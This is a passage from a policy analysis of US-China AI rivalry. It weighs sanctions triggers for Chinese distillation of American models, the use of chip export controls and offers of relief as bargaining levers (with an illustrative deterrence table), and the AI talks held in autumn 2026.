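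A volume limit would not help much, because it would catch heavy customers and miss copiers who opened more accounts. The agencies counted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) across millions of exchanges. Five billion tokens spread over 1,000 accounts is 5 million each, which a software company could use in ordinary work.

Permission is a clearer test. Developers legitimately distil their own large models into cheaper ones, according to Shepard's *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (2026), but critics regard the practice as improper when it is done without approval. The agencies likewise stressed that the Chinese companies had broken American developers' terms of use. But private companies write those terms, so if breaking them triggered a government sanction, OpenAI or Anthropic could widen the trigger by editing a contract. The next day, China's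 commerce ministry called the terms' geographic restrictions unfair and accused Washington of endorsing them, according to The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). It also alleged a double standard, because American companies distil Chinese models. That charge is weaker if permission is the test, since the ministry says China shares its open models with American companies.

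Deception may be the best basis for a trigger. The agencies described a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from, and Shepard reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of using thousands of fraudulent accounts. A trigger could cover a specific deceptive act, such as opening more than 100 accounts under false identities to train a competing model. It would not apply to distillation done without deception, and developers could document violations from their own records.

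Blaming the Chinese state would still be difficult. NSA, CISA and FBI wrote only that the Chinese government "likely" knew of the campaigns, which does not show that it ordered them. The agencies also place DeepSeek's copying between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet their list of copied models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Such errors would matter far more in a determination that brought sanctions than they do in a warning to companies.

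Congress has not defined the trigger more precisely. *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* (The Straits Times) describes a House bill that would have the government identify Chinese and Russian users of "improper" query-and-copy techniques, then consider them for the Entity List or for sanctions under IEEPA. Officials would judge both whether the conduct was improper and whether to punish it. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), the government had listed nobody over distillation by mid-October. Anthropic had meanwhile changed its software to make copying harder.

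Taking away chips may also be a poor penalty for copying American models. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied them partly to save on computing, so a company with fewer chips has more to gain from copying. The penalty would therefore raise both B and C in the inequality for defined threats.

Smuggling raises the same problems of proof and delay. The Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes* reports that two senators want to extend the time limit for export-control cases from five years to ten because smuggling operations often take more than five years to uncover and prosecute. A penalty imposed six years after the smuggling may fall on a different government from the one in power at the time.

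Both triggers would be easier to apply if they depended on what a government did after it received evidence. They would also be less open-ended than BIS's November warning to countries that tolerate evasion. Washington could give the government company names and records of shipments or fraudulent accounts, allow it 90 days to investigate, and impose restrictions if it did nothing. There would be a clear date for any failure to act, and the state would clearly be responsible for it but could still correct it by acting late. Washington would have to reveal some of what it knew. A government could also stage an investigation for show, so the demand would need to name a concrete result, such as closing a company or returning the chips.

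### More controls or an offer of relief

A threat deters when (p − q)C is larger than B. China has reason to think that p and q are close, because the United States has repeatedly tightened the chip controls it imposed in October 2022 without tying them to anything China did about AI. The table uses invented numbers. China would gain 30 (B) from an act that the United States wants to prevent, and would lose 100 (C) from further controls. China puts the chance of further controls at 80% if it acts (p) and 70% if it does not (q). R is the value of relief, s is the chance of getting it by holding back, and t is the chance of getting it without holding back.

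| What Washington does | (p − q)C | (s − t)R | Total | More than 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens more controls | 10 | 0 | 10 | No |
| Also offers relief worth 60 (s = 0.6, t = 0.1) | 10 | 30 | 40 | Yes |
| Also offers relief worth only 20 (same s and t) | 10 | 10 | 20 | No |
| Also offers relief that China expects anyway (s = t) | 10 | 0 | 10 | No |
| Threatens, but credibly promises no new controls otherwise (q = 0.3) | 50 | 0 | 50 | Yes |

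At talks on AI safety in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials tied progress to the unwinding of chip controls, according to former Biden officials cited by The Korea Times. By September 2026 they had stopped raising the subject in such talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution attributes this to China's growing confidence in its own chips, and Beijing's rationing of the H200 fits that explanation. The consultant Paul Triolo suggests instead that neither side can risk being seen to concede anything. If Chan is right, R has fallen, and China would concede less in return for relief now than it would have in 2024.

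Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. It argues that better algorithms and smuggling have already weakened the controls, so Washington has less to offer in negotiations than it thinks. That seems too strong as a general claim, since Chinese companies had ordered millions of weaker Nvidia cards by November. But demand from buyers does not make the Chinese government willing to accept limits on AI in exchange for relief from the controls.

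American officials have also made it seem that China will get relief by waiting. In November, President Trump suggested that the United States might sell China Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. If Beijing believes that, good conduct can only get it the chips sooner. By contrast, if Congress banned Blackwell sales by law, s would fall, because the president could not deliver what he had promised.

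The last row of the table may therefore be the most promising. Triolo thinks that in September Beijing sought assurances against new controls, and the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that stopping the spiral of controls was "very important for China". Washington could promise restraint without giving up any chips. But the promise would be hard to believe, because Washington tightened the rules on rented computing power three days before the two presidents met, and Congress is considering further controls on chipmaking equipment.

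One objection to offering relief is that nobody can take chips back. If China received 100,000 Blackwells in return for limiting its training runs and then broke the limits, it would keep the chips and any models it had trained on them. Washington could reduce the loss by delivering 10,000 a quarter, so that a breach after a year would leave China with 40,000. It could also offer rented computing power in a third country, which the operator could cut off the same day. Hendrycks and colleagues describe chips that stop working unless the supplier regularly renews a cryptographic authorisation. Each method makes relief easier to withdraw but also worth less to Beijing, which would depend on continued American goodwill. Selling chips is still safer than selling the machines that make them, because chips are replaced within a few years, while a factory keeps producing new ones.

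A more basic objection is that the controls were meant to deny China the chips, so offering relief to get a better deal would defeat their purpose. The strength of this objection depends on why Washington wanted to deny China the chips. If it wanted to prevent China from building a dangerous model, a training limit that inspectors could verify might achieve that more directly than a shortage of chips. If it wanted to keep a lead, as Sullivan and Raimondo said, no Chinese policy on AI safety would be a reason to sell, and offering a condition for lifting the controls would be dishonest. Officials still mostly speak as if the goal is to keep a lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the November summit that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

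### The talks of autumn 2026

The two governments met repeatedly that autumn but published no condition linking chips to conduct on AI. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the United States had taken export controls that were national security issues "off the table", and China's list of eight results from the summit did not mention these controls. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. China's account of that meeting did not mention chips, and the United States did not publish its own account in the days that followed.

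A promise about human involvement would be a weak trigger even if it carried a penalty. Outsiders can't see how an army uses its software, and an officer who approves every suggestion within seconds is arguably still involved.

Beijing came closer to stating its own conditions. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, and separately if Washington went ahead with the November rule. Analysts who spoke to CNA took these threats seriously because China had responded to the Affiliates Rule with controls on rare earths.

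The plans for the dialogue include some elements that could be used in future triggers. Bessent said on November 10 that it would cover pre-release testing of advanced models, human control, and direct reporting of serious incidents, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Shared tests could eventually give both sides a common measure of capability, and the reporting channel could carry the kind of notice that starts a 90-day clock. Bessent did not say whether the channel was working yet.
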